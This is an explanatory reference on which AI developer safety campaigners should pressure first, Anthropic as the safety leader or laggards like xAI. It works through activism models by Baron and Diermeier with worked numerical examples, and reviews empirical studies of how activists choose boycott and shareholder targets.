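# Which AI developer to pressure first, and whether safety practices spread from one company to the next

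## Leader first or laggard first: the question and its terms

A corporate campaign is an organised attempt by outsiders to change what a company does by pressuring it directly, rather than by asking a government to regulate it. The outsiders may be a charity, a group of shareholders or a protest movement. They make a demand and threaten the company with bad publicity, lost customers, or trouble with investors or staff. Few groups have the resources to do this to a whole industry at once, so a campaign usually has to begin with one company.

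Groups that want AI developers to act more safely can choose which one to pressure first in two broad ways. They can start with the developer that cares most about its reputation, win a change there, and then present that change to its rivals as an example. Or they can start with the developers that have the weakest practices, on the grounds that the danger is greatest there and that a promise from a careful company does little to reduce it.

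The pressure on Anthropic in late 2026 fits the first approach. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents itself as a safety company and was about to sell shares to the public. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), announced that it had joined scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in signing the "MisAnthropic Statement". The signatories object that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself and yet races to build it. Their lever is the company's safety branding, and nobody could pull that lever on a developer that had never claimed to be careful. (Whether they also hope to turn an Anthropic concession on its rivals is a separate matter. Pressing the leader is only the first half of a leader-first strategy.)

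A laggard-first campaign might open with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) that xAI had received a failing grade in the AI Safety Index, a ranking by the Future of Life Institute, and had not answered the institute's questionnaire. Campaigners could ask xAI to do something its rivals already do, without waiting for a practice to spread from one company to another.

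Each strategy depends on an assumption that could be false. The leader-first strategy assumes that other companies will adopt the concessions the leader makes. If they don't, campaigners have focused their effort on the company that needed pressure least, and may have put the most careful developer at a competitive disadvantage. The laggard-first strategy assumes that outsiders can influence a company that has so far been untroubled by its poor reputation.

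### The developers

A frontier developer is a company building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic began when Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, left OpenAI with several colleagues at the end of 2020, as he recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. xAI now also goes by SpaceXAI, the name used in the share prospectus described in the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). According to that prospectus, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity under terms that run into 2029, so the leader is a very large customer of a laggard. Mistral is a French company that releases "open-weight" models, which anyone can download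 and modify. The main Chinese companies include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### Soft or hard, leading or lagging

The target is the company that a campaign singles out with a demand and a threat. A soft target is likely to give way, often because its reputation matters to its business. A hard target is unlikely to give way, either on principle or because a campaign does it little harm. Leader and laggard refer instead to the companies with the strongest and weakest published safety practices at a given date. The date is part of the definition because rankings change. Axios reported that between two editions of the AI Safety Index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

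People easily confuse the two distinctions, because a company with good practices tends to advertise them and so has a reputation to lose. Anthropic has many of the marks of a soft target. Its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares, must list whatever might hurt investors, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei's own reputation is on the list. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) quotes another warning from the filing, that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could damage the reputation of the whole industry and Anthropic's business with it. Such lists partly reflect lawyers' caution, since a company has every reason to name too many risks. They are still decent evidence that reputation matters to Anthropic, though poor evidence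 of how much the company would give up to protect it.

Anthropic looks like a hard target for the demand that many campaigners care about most, which is to slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with access close to an employee's, but will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. By his reading, the core of the business plan is using AI to build better AI faster, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A demand to slow down while its rivals do not therefore threatens the business far more than a demand to admit some auditors. A company can be a soft target for one demand and a hard target for another, so whether Anthropic is a soft target depends on what campaigners ask it to do.

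Anthropic is still a leader despite this. It came first in the July index, with a C+, even though the reviewers counted it among four companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause development at specified danger points. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the moment requires.

Laggards also differ from one another. Mistral, which also failed, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers build in their own safety controls, and that it is itself dangerous for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe. Campaigners who wanted Mistral to adopt the practices of closed developers would face a disagreement of principle. DeepSeek and xAI did not answer the questionnaire, so it is unclear whether they object, don't care, or would give in quickly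 if a large customer complained.

A concession is a change in practice, or a public promise of one, that a company makes in response to pressure. A company's practice can fall far short of its promise. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* notes that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined Amodei's call in September 2026 for a slowdown in AI development. Within weeks, a laggard's chief had publicly agreed with the leader's, but calling for an industry-wide slowdown does not commit any single company to anything.

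Competitive matching means that a company adopts a practice because a rival has adopted it. In a probable example from September 2026, Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "quickly endorsed" the move, in the words of a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Both companies have since committed to the practice, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the commitments are voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what the outsiders see.

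A cascade is a series of adoptions in which each one makes the next more likely. If ten companies change their practices in the same month because of a new law, that is not a cascade, because the law caused each change separately. A race to the top is a contest in which companies raise their standards to keep up with rivals or to avoid becoming the next target.

### Anthropic's theory and Adler's objection

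Anthropic's founders also call their own strategy a "race to the top", and did so well before anyone tried to use it on them. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (November 2024), Amodei calls it a "theory of change" that aims to "push the other players to do the right thing by setting an example". Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists it among the company's values, with the claim that developers should have to compete to build the safest systems and that "the market agrees". Fortune (2025) summarises Amodei's view of the alternative as a race to the bottom, in which companies release products as fast as they can regardless of the risks.

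Amodei's favourite example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Anthropic set up an early team under Chris Olah, one of its founders, and published the results for three or four years without any commercial use for them. Other companies then set up their own teams. Amodei says some people there found the work inspiring, while others worried about the comparison, because "no one wants to look like the irresponsible actor". Recruitment also helped. When new staff said interpretability had drawn them to Anthropic, he told them to tell the employers they had turned down. Once rivals catch up, Anthropic loses its advantage and has to find a new practice to lead on, and so the companies "bid up the importance of doing the right thing". Time's *Inside Anthropic* reports the same belief, that the way Anthropic competes in the market can set off this race.

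If this is right, campaigners should pressure the leader first. It already wants to be ahead and needs a new practice to stay there, and its rivals watch what it does.

Steven Adler doubts that this is enough. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the global race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble" when he left the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. In April 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, that competition does improve some things. When a model turns out to be untrustworthy, customers complain, the developer hurries out a fix, and the fix puts pressure on any rival with the same fault. But he argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Every relevant developer has to adopt practices that are safe enough, and a race on safety can leave one of them out or bring all of them to a point that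 is still inadequate. Adler calls this the adoption problem, and he proposes pairing the race with regulation, which he describes as "lifting up the floor". He adds that Anthropic has not, to his knowledge, claimed that the race would suffice alone.

The two men also disagree about the history. Anthropic was the first developer to publish a responsible scaling policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. At the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, Amodei said that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit". Adler points out that Meta took 17 months. Some rivals may well have moved quickly, but Amodei was wrong to say they all did. Adler's argument depends on that point, because good behaviour by five developers does not prevent a harm that a careless sixth can cause alone, for instance by releasing a model that helps people make biological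 weapons.

At the same event, Amodei gave another example that counts against his theory, although he did not present it that way. Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and the race started. Rivals may not have known about the delay, in which case they could not have followed Anthropic's example. Still, setting up an interpretability team costs much less than giving up six months of sales, and one would expect cheaper practices to spread more easily. Rivals that watch the leader also notice when it loosens a promise, and they can copy that too.

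### Five channels, and how to tell them apart

Similar practices at several companies do not prove that any of them influenced the others. Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, a May 2026 post on his personal blog, makes this objection to Anthropic's account, arguing that shared pressure from regulators could have produced similar safety frameworks without a race. This matters to campaigners because those who press the leader are relying on practices to spread to other companies by particular routes, of which there are at least five.

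Fear of being the next target can move a company even if it has no goodwill. The company sees campaigners hurt a competitor, or sees the competitor settle, and gives way before campaigners target it.

In Amodei's interpretability story, practices spread through competition for customers and staff, which works without campaigners. This competition should have the most effect on faults that buyers notice and on practices that matter to the people companies want to hire. It should have little effect on dangers to third parties.

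A shared template helps a safety practice spread by reducing the work of adopting it. Anthropic worked out its scaling policy with the researcher Paul Christiano and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The policy has what Amodei calls an if-then structure: if a model passes a certain capability level, certain security measures follow. Once such a policy is public, other companies can adapt it instead of writing their own from scratch.

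Joint promises to governments bind everyone who signs them, at least politically. Leaders of the main American developers signed one at the White House in late September 2026, committing them to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

A law binds companies that would never adopt safety practices voluntarily. Anthropic has proposed one that, according to The Decoder, would require large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. But legislation is slow, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello to another tree. If a practice spreads across the industry in weeks, a law probably wasn't the cause, unless companies were acting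 early to shape or prevent a bill.

Each channel should leave different traces:

| Channel | Timing | Wording | Stated reasons | Where the pressure is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being the next target | Soon after campaigners hurt or win over a rival | Close to the campaigners' demand | Companies rarely admit it; campaigners may claim it too readily | Companies beyond the campaigners' reach do not adopt |
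| Customers and staff | After a rival starts to win contracts or recruits with the practice | Varies; appears in sales and hiring material | Requests from buyers or employees | Companies adopt with no campaign anywhere near them |
| Shared template | After a usable draft becomes public | Same structure, categories and terms | Credit to the drafters | Companies adopt unprompted if the practice is cheap |
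| Joint promise | Bunches around a summit or signing | Follows the joint text | Cites the promise | Companies that did not sign stay out |
| Law | Bunches before a legal deadline | Uses the statute's terms | Cites the law | Unwilling companies comply inside the jurisdiction; those outside it do not |

The last column is usually the strongest evidence. If a company that nobody pressed adopts the practice just as fast as the companies under pressure, the pressure probably did little. Stated reasons are the weakest evidence, since a company would rather say it acted on its values than admit it acted out of fear. An unflattering admission is stronger, such as Amodei's remark at the Council on Foreign Relations that sometimes a rival does "something great and we follow them". Similar wording is good evidence of copying, but it could also mean that both companies took advice from the same nonprofit.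 Timing is mainly useful for ruling out explanations.

The evaluators at Anthropic are a fair test of this. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access, and cited both the company's own commitment of the month before and the White House accord. Amodei's pledge came before the accord, so the accord cannot have caused it. The accord may still have helped turn the pledge into access a few weeks later, but Anthropic's explanation does not show whether it did. A company that signed the accord without an earlier pledge would be more informative. If it too lets evaluators in, the accord probably contributed.

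## Models of which company an activist should pick

Economists who study corporate campaigns call them private politics. In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron and Diermeier (2005) treat a campaign as an offer from one activist group to one company, and work out which company the group should approach. They recommend a soft target, preferably one that the group can hurt with few resources and that would lose little by making the change. The short algebra behind this advice shows how much it depends on the assumptions.

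### The campaign as an offer

In the model, the activist makes a demand and threatens to harm the company if it refuses, as in any corporate campaign, but also promises a reward if it agrees. The reward might be public praise, a seal of approval or a credible promise to leave the company alone afterwards. The company agrees if the change costs no more than the combined value of the reward and the avoided harm.

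Baron and Diermeier assume that a company is "responsive" with probability p, meaning that it treats the activist's offer as a question of profit, and "recalcitrant" with probability 1 − p, meaning that it refuses on principle, whatever the terms. The activist knows p but not which kind of company it faces. A soft target is a company with a high p. The activist must also spend resources whether the company agrees or refuses. It must deliver the reward if the company agrees and carry out the threat if the company refuses, because otherwise the next company will not believe its threats.

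In the worked example, γ is the value the activist puts on one unit of change, and η is what that unit costs the company. A reward of size r costs the activist αr² and a harm of size h costs βh², so each extra unit of reward or harm costs the activist more than the one before.

The activist raises its demand until a responsive company is only just willing to accept. If D is the amount of change demanded, this happens when ηD = r + h. It then has to choose r and h. An extra unit of reward buys change worth γ/η, and the activist gets the change and pays for the reward in the same event, when the company agrees. The size of the reward therefore does not depend on p. An extra unit of harm buys the same change, but the activist gets the change with probability p and pays for the harm with probability 1 − p. The softer the company, the less often the activist has to carry out its threat, so the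 larger the threat it can afford to make. The solution is:

- reward: r = γ / (2ηα)
- harm: h = pγ / (2ηβ(1 − p))
- demand: D = γ(pα + (1 − p)β) / (2η²αβ(1 − p))
- the activist's expected gain after its costs: G = pγD / 2

Setting γ, η, α and β to 1 leaves only p to vary:

| | Soft company (p = 0.8) | Hard company (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Threatened harm | 2 | 0.125 |
| Demand | 2.5 | 0.625 |
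| Expected change (p × demand) | 2 | 0.125 |
| Activist's expected gain | 1.0 | 0.0625 |

The activist demands four times as much from the soft company as from the hard one and expects sixteen times the gain. Its threat against the soft company is four times the size of the reward it offers, and the ratio is reversed for the hard company.

The sixteen-to-one ratio is probably too high. The demand is already 10 at p = 0.95 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Baron and Diermeier point out that the activist's budget would stop this, and when donations are the constraint, the demand rises only in proportion to p. Carrying out a threat of 2 costs the activist 4, four times what it expected to gain from the whole campaign, so it will be tempted to walk away if a supposedly soft company refuses. According to a reader's notes on Baron and Diermeier (2006), the next version of *Strategic Activism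 and Nonmarket Strategy*, the activist has a reason not to follow through when p is high enough, so the likeliest targets face a milder campaign than the one in the table.

In this example, the activist values a company's tenth improvement as much as its first, so the company's current practices do not appear in the formula for the gain. A leader and a laggard with the same p are therefore equally good targets. Baron and Diermeier call the effect of current practices on the gain ambiguous in the general case. It is hard to believe that every improvement in AI safety is equally valuable, since a company's first security policy presumably reduces risk more than the fifth revision of one. So the model gives campaigners a reason to prefer soft companies to hard ones, but no reason to prefer leaders to laggards.

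The model does help with a company that is soft on one demand and hard on another, because p and η are specific to each pairing of company and demand. Anthropic, for example, seems soft on outside evaluators and hard on slowing down. If a concession costs the company twice as much per unit, the demand and the gain both fall to a quarter, so the soft company's gain drops from 1.0 to 0.25 before any change in p. If Anthropic would refuse a demand on strategic grounds, p is low as well, and Anthropic loses its remaining appeal as a target for that demand.

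Companies can also fight. In an extension of the model, the target spends f on resistance, and the campaign succeeds with probability θh / (θh + f), where θ measures public support for the cause. If each unit of resistance costs the company k, and the result becomes clear after a fraction δ of the campaign's planned length, the probability of success comes to √(θk / (1 − δ)). The threat h has disappeared from the expression, because the company meets a threat twice as large with twice the resistance. With θk = 0.25 and a quick result (δ = 0), the activist wins half the time whatever it threatens. It can improve its odds by choosing a cause that the public supports, or a company that finds resistance expensive, but not by shouting louder. (This holds when the cost of fighting rises in a straight line. If each unit of resistance costs more than the last, a larger threat does help somewhat.)

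### Competing not to be chosen

A company that expects a campaign might do better to change before the campaign starts. Suppose the activist can promise to spare a company that improves enough on its own. At p = 0.8, the activist will accept any voluntary change larger than 1, because it expects to gain 1 from campaigning. The company will offer up to 2, because a larger change would hurt it more than the threatened harm. They can therefore agree on a change between 1 and 2, well below the demand of 2.5, and the activist saves its money for another target.

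If there are two identical companies and the activist can run only one campaign, each company can send the activist to the other by improving slightly more. They bid each other up until another improvement would cost a company more than the campaign would. Baron and Diermeier liken this to an auction for the right to be left alone and call the result a race to the top. In Amodei's version, companies want to look responsible and attract recruits, but here they improve only so that the activist will target their rival.

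In the 2005 draft, Baron and Diermeier's equations imply that each company ends up below the demand the activist would have made in a campaign, although the text says each company exceeds it. Each company stops at h/η, which is 2 when p = 0.8, while the campaign demand is 2.5. The campaign demand is higher because the activist backs it with both harm and reward, while a company that moves early is only trying to escape the harm. The total still rises, because two companies at 2 each make 4, compared with an expected 2 from a campaign against one of them, or 2.5 if that campaign were certain to succeed.

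The later version makes a claim that fits the equations. According to the reader's notes, Baron and Diermeier wrote in 2006 that the race produces greater "aggregate" change than targeting a single company, and that relying more on harm than on reward is enough for this. In the equations, two companies at h/η each together exceed one full demand of (h + r)/η exactly when h is larger than r. The 2006 abstract is the same as that of Baron and Diermeier (2007), published in the *Journal of Economics & Management Strategy*, so the weaker claim was probably the one published.

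The equations for the race treat an early concession as something the activist gets instead of a campaign. If the improvement would stay in place even if the activist campaigned anyway, then in the linear example the company is as attractive a target as it was before, because current practices do not affect the gain. The activist then has no reason to move on to the rival unless it has promised to. Baron and Diermeier say the race happens whether or not the activist can make such a promise, and on this point the draft looks too optimistic.

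If the promise is believable and one company is soft and the other hard, the race leads the activist to press the hard company, even though the soft one was the original target. Using the figures in the table, the soft company can divert the campaign by volunteering a change of about 0.94, the difference between the two expected gains. The activist accepts this modest concession and turns to the hard company, which would volunteer 0.125 at most.

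The race also depends on companies being unsure who will be targeted next. If a group has made clear that it will press Anthropic whatever anyone else does, its other potential targets have no reason to compete to avoid being chosen. The same applies to a group that will only ever target xAI.

### Two ways early pressure can backfire

Without a believable promise, a company that concedes early can regret it. Suppose the soft company volunteers a change of 1 and the activist campaigns anyway. The activist offers the same reward and threatens the same harm, but demands a further change of 2.5. The company ends up 3 worse off, compared with 2 if it had waited. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A company that foresees it withholds the concession, and the activist loses a change it could have had without a campaign.

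Activists can overcome the problem by building a reputation for sparing companies that move early. Baron and Diermeier think they are well placed to do this, since an activist group runs many more campaigns than a typical company faces. But a group can make promises only for itself. When Starbucks accommodated moderate groups, more radical ones targeted it. The same could easily happen in AI, where groups want different things. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators employee-like access in October 2026 and faced the MisAnthropic Statement in November. The signatories had made no promise to Anthropic and were asking for something different, but executives at a rival company may not notice the difference.

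Pressure can also backfire by giving soft companies a reason to act like hard ones, since an activist threatens soft companies more aggressively. A soft company can fight shareholder resolutions, sue its regulator instead of settling, and quarrel with activists in public. These actions are a greater burden for a soft company than for a hard one, which would take them anyway. In the model, a soft company takes them more often when the activist cares more about the issue and when the activist can inflict harm more easily.

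Suppose half of all companies are hard (p = 0.8) and half are soft (p = 0.2), and every soft company passes itself off as hard. The activist then has to treat each of them as p = 0.5. Under the formulas above, a soft company's loss from a campaign falls from 2 to 0.5, while a hard company's loss rises from 0.125 to 0.5. The activist's expected gain is 0.25, compared with 1.0 from a company it knew to be soft. So when campaigners punish a company for being approachable, they make other soft companies harder to identify.

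xAI and DeepSeek, which left the AI Safety Index's questionnaire unanswered, may therefore be soft companies acting hard. Anthropic, on the other hand, could hardly pass itself off as hard after years of advertising its care.

### Radical groups and harder companies

The 2005 model has one activist, who has good reason to pick the company that is easiest to pressure. *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (Baron, 2016) models many companies, some more vulnerable than others, and many groups, some moderate and some radical, that compete for donors. Companies have to decide how much to improve before they know whether any group will target them. There are more companies than groups, so each company has a chance of not being targeted. The groups still have leverage, because the resources for a single campaign worry many companies at once. Stronger threats lead to fewer campaigns, since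 more companies have already improved to prevent them.

The groups in this model cannot promise to spare any company, yet companies still improve early. This seems to be because the model changes an assumption, making a campaign's chance of success depend on the company's practices as well as its vulnerability. Improving therefore makes a company a worse target, even without a promise. Which assumption is more accurate probably varies with the issue. It may be hard to raise public anger at a company with decent practices, unless the company has also boasted about them.

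Soft companies are still the more attractive targets for every group, and it costs them more to keep the groups away, so some take the chance that they won't be noticed. Radical groups, however, are a threat to some harder companies that moderate groups don't threaten, and companies have to concede more to satisfy them. If that is right, a movement with a radical wing can reach companies that a moderate movement cannot, and rival groups, some targeting leaders first and others laggards, may partly be dividing the work between them.

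Some companies are too hard for any group to pressure and simply maximise their profits. Baron thinks campaigners may still reach them through suppliers and customers, as the Rainforest Action Network did when it pressed retailers to stop buying from loggers. Anthropic is such a customer, since it has a contract for computing capacity from SpaceXAI. This approach would be unusual, because campaigners would have to press Anthropic, the leader, to make it press SpaceXAI, the laggard.

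*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) models how activist groups with different methods affect each other. A cooperative group works with one company, endorsing it and shielding it from attack, while a confrontational group campaigns against the other company. Both companies therefore bid to work with the cooperative group. If neither has an advantage, each offers the value of the endorsement plus the harm it would avoid. In the paper's numerical example, the endorsement is worth $20, so each company offers $50 when the confrontational group threatens $30 of harm and $65 when it threatens $45.

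The cooperative group benefits from the confrontational group's threats, so it has a reason to help pay for them. If it transfers $10, the harm rises from $30 to $45, and the total concession from the two companies rises from $80 to $110. Sociologists call a similar pattern the radical flank effect, in which an extreme group makes a moderate one more effective. A group can also switch roles. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, then in 2009 decided the company was lagging behind Burger King and Wendy's and ran a campaign against it.

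People played these roles in an online experiment about internet privacy, which produced 837 usable responses. One of the two companies already had a basic privacy policy and the other had none, but they were equally costly to move. When players in the cooperative role chose a partner, 69% picked the company with the policy, even though both companies' offers came from the same range. Confrontational players who could set a separate budget for each company spent about $21 against the company without a policy and about $12 against the other. The players' pay gave them no reason to go easier on the company with the policy. The people playing that company seem to have expected this treatment, since they made lower offers.

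The experiment measured attitudes and did not test the theory, as its authors say. The players were online workers paid $1.00 to $1.50 for a few minutes' play, and professional campaigners may be less swayed by emotion. But campaign groups depend on donors, who may share the players' instinct that the worst company deserves the harshest treatment. A campaign that targets the leader first has to overcome that instinct, and the leader can exploit it by doing less.

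### How closely the companies compete

These models mostly leave out how a concession affects the company's position in its market. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* (Abito, Diermeier and Besanko, 2019) models an activist choosing between two companies in the same industry, and finds that the choice depends on how closely they compete. If their products are different enough for each to keep its own customers, the activist tends to choose the company more inclined to regulate itself, such as the market leader or the more patient of the two. If customers switch easily, as they do in commodity industries, the activist chooses the less inclined company.

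A concession raises a company's costs, and where customers switch easily, the company loses business to a less responsible competitor, which offsets some of the benefit. When the two companies are in different industries, Abito and colleagues find that the activist is likely to choose the one with the weaker reputation or the greater sensitivity to reputation. An activist may therefore target a well-known retailer rather than the supplier that does the damage. Diermeier, Abito and Besanko (2016) conclude in *Corporate Reputational Dynamics, Private Regulation, and Activist Pressure* that a confrontational activist is more likely to target a company whose brand depends on good citizenship.

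AI developers are hard to place on this scale. Many business customers can easily switch from one developer's model to another's, which makes the industry look like timber and favours pressing the laggard. Other customers, and many recruits, choose Anthropic because of what it claims to stand for, which makes it look more like coffee. Inexpensive safety measures, such as publishing a framework, would hardly shift customers either way, so a developer's place on the scale matters most for expensive demands such as delaying a model.

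### Adding influence on rivals

Baron and Diermeier mention that fear of being the next target can set off a "domino effect", but they say their model cannot determine whether an activist should approach companies one at a time or all at once. They do describe some of the effects involved. Conceding first leaves a company with higher costs than its rivals, so it is more reluctant to concede and the activist has to ask for less. Once it has conceded, it has a reason to urge its rivals to do the same. A victory also brings in donations, so the second company may face a stronger campaign than the first.

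The calculation that follows is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. It sets aside the cost of campaigning and scores a target by

value = chance of concession × (own change + spillover rate × change available at rivals)

Own change is the improvement at the target itself. The spillover rate is the share of the possible improvement at rivals that results from the target's concession. Suppose rivals could improve by 10 units in total. A soft leader has a 0.8 chance of conceding, an own change of 1 unit, and a spillover rate of 0.1. A hard laggard has a 0.2 chance of conceding, an own change of 4 units, and a spillover rate of 0.5.

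| Assumptions | Soft leader | Hard laggard |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| No spillover from either | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leader's spillover rate is 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Laggard's spillover rate is also 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Laggard's chance of conceding is 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Only 7 units available at the laggard's rivals | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Without spillover, the leader and the laggard are equally good targets, because the leader is four times as likely to concede and the laggard has four times as much to improve. With these numbers, the choice therefore depends entirely on spillover, and the laggard is the better target only if its concession spreads more than four times as much as the leader's. The laggard is slightly better until the leader's spillover rate passes 0.125.

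A safeguard adopted by a careless company could be four times as contagious as one adopted by a careful company. When a company known for carelessness adopts a safeguard, its rivals can no longer excuse themselves by pointing at it, and they learn that campaigners can beat a difficult opponent. When Anthropic adopts a safeguard, its rivals can dismiss it as typical of Anthropic. But a careful leader may write a policy that others can copy, which a reluctant laggard is unlikely to do. There is no obvious reason for the laggard's advantage to be as large as four to one, and nobody has measured it for AI companies.

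The last row of the table makes a small correction for the two companies having different rivals. The leader's rivals include the laggard, which could improve by 4 units, while the laggard's rivals include the leader, which could improve by only 1. If the remaining companies could improve by 6 units in total, the leader's rivals have 10 units of possible improvement and the laggard's have 7, which makes the leader the better target. A correction this small should not change a decision. If it does, campaigners can conclude that their estimates are too rough to base a choice on.

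A spillover rate can also be negative if a concession slows the leader down and customers move to less careful rivals. A rate of −0.05 halves the leader's score from 0.8 to 0.4. The calculation also ignores what a group can do next. A group that starts with the hard laggard loses four times in five on these numbers, and Baron and Diermeier expect a public defeat to reduce donations, which leaves less money for a second campaign.

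## Studies of whom activists target and whose concession others copy

Ranking targets with a model requires numbers, and the two most important are the chance that a company gives way and the effect of its concession on other companies. Researchers have studied both using records of real campaigns, mostly against large American companies and all outside AI.

### Whom activists choose

Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, built a simple model of a campaign and tested its predictions on American environmental campaigns between 1988 and 2003. Breitinger and Bonardi (2016), in *Private Politics Daily*, report that the data cover 552 campaigns against 273 companies, and summarise one result as showing that activists were less likely to target small and obscure companies. Lenox and Eesley also argue that activists should prefer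 companies short of cash, since a rich company can pay lawyers and publicists to fight back. This argument applies however well a company behaves, so among AI developers it counts against pressuring Google or Meta, regardless of their safety practices at the time.

*Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) tested whether a good reputation protects companies from boycotts or attracts them, and found that it attracts them. A company was more likely to face a boycott if it had a better reputation, and also if it had announced more good works in the previous six months. King and McDonnell offer two explanations. People expect more of a company that claims to be responsible, so its lapses are more noticeable and do more damage. Activists also want publicity for their cause, and targeting a famous company brings it.

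*Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) can be used to estimate the size of this tendency. It covers 221 cases of listed companies facing boycotts that six national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005, and records whether each company was in the top, middle or bottom third of *Fortune* magazine's "Most Admired Companies" or unranked. About 63% were ranked. The reported averages imply that at least about 46% of the ranked companies were in the top third, compared with 33% if they were spread evenly. The figure for all boycotts is probably lower, because newspapers prefer stories about famous companies and leave some boycotts of obscure ones unreported.

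*Fortune* bases its ranking on surveys of executives and industry analysts, so it measures business prestige, which a company can have despite bad conduct. When researchers measured conduct, they found the reverse pattern. Rehbein, Waddock and Graves (2004) analysed 1,944 shareholder resolutions on labour and the environment against 600 American companies in the 1990s, and found that companies with worse social records received significantly more of them. Both results could hold if activists prefer targets with a good reputation and a poor record, or if the people who file resolutions choose targets differently from the people who call boycotts. There is some support for the second explanation. *Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics*, published by strategy+business, describes a database of campaigns against 331 large American companies going back to 1971, in which different types of activist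 chose different companies and tactics.

In *Taking Aim*, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) propose that activists favor two kinds of target: companies that gave way in the past, because they look like easy wins, and companies that refused, because they make good villains, which helps to recruit supporters. Companies in between should attract the fewest campaigns. They set out to test this on 300 large companies over fifteen years.

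King and McDonnell's findings give some support to pressuring the leader first, since the features that draw activists to a reputable company also give them leverage over it. But activists who choose a company for the publicity have no particular plan for its rivals. In a 2013 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Sharon Gilad points out that responsible companies therefore attract pressure and improve further, while irresponsible ones attract little and have little reason to change. That is an argument for pressuring laggards first, because other activists will neglect them.

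Campaigners are likely to neglect Chinese developers in particular. Breitinger and Bonardi studied criticism of 451 multinationals in the media and online between 2006 and 2009. Criticizing a company takes much less effort than campaigning against it, yet critics still concentrated on large, visible companies, on businesses that sell directly to consumers, and on companies from rich, well-educated countries where the public cares about the environment. Activists seem to work where they have a sympathetic audience, and if AI campaigners do the same, they will mostly press companies in San Francisco and London.

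### Why campaign success rates mislead

Campaign groups often publish the share of their campaigns that succeeded. This share is weak evidence of how a campaign against a different company would go, because the groups chose companies they expected to beat.

Suppose there are 100 companies, of which 20 are soft and would concede 80% of the time, and 80 are hard and would concede 20% of the time. A group that picked targets at random would win 32% of its campaigns. A group that picked eight soft companies and two hard ones should win about 68%, but its chance against a hard laggard would still be only 20%.

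The record can also understate success. Breitinger and Bonardi point out that both sides have good reason to settle before an expensive fight, so a full campaign tends to mean that negotiation has failed. Suppose a group writes privately to 20 companies, 12 agree, and two of the other eight give in after a public campaign. A count based on newspaper reports would give two wins out of eight, or 25%, although the group got what it wanted from 14 of the 20. The count would also miss companies that improved out of fear before anyone wrote to them.

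It is harder to tell whether the company would have changed anyway. A group that asks a careful company for something its own staff already want may win quickly but achieve nothing, because the change was already coming. This especially inflates the apparent success of leader-first campaigns. There are few past laggard-first campaigns to learn from, and those may have targeted companies that someone had reason to think were weakening.

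Researchers partly address this by comparing the companies activists chose with similar ones they left alone. McDonnell and King matched each boycotted company with others of similar size and reputation, which lets them separate the effect of a boycott from changes affecting all big companies. Matching does not account for things activists know and researchers don't, such as that a senior manager is already arguing for the change.

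Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2026), in *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, used data on individual chemicals at individual plants and found that companies targeted by environmental activist investors cut the emissions from their production. Air quality near the plants also improved, so the change was not only in what the companies reported. AI campaigners have no comparable independent measurement and mostly have to judge a concession by the documents a developer publishes.

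### What companies do under pressure

Boycotts rarely hurt sales much. Brayden King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that the best predictor of a boycott's success is how much media attention it generates, and that the most successful boycotts typically focus on a single high-profile company. This favours targeting a well-known company that is likely to yield to pressure.

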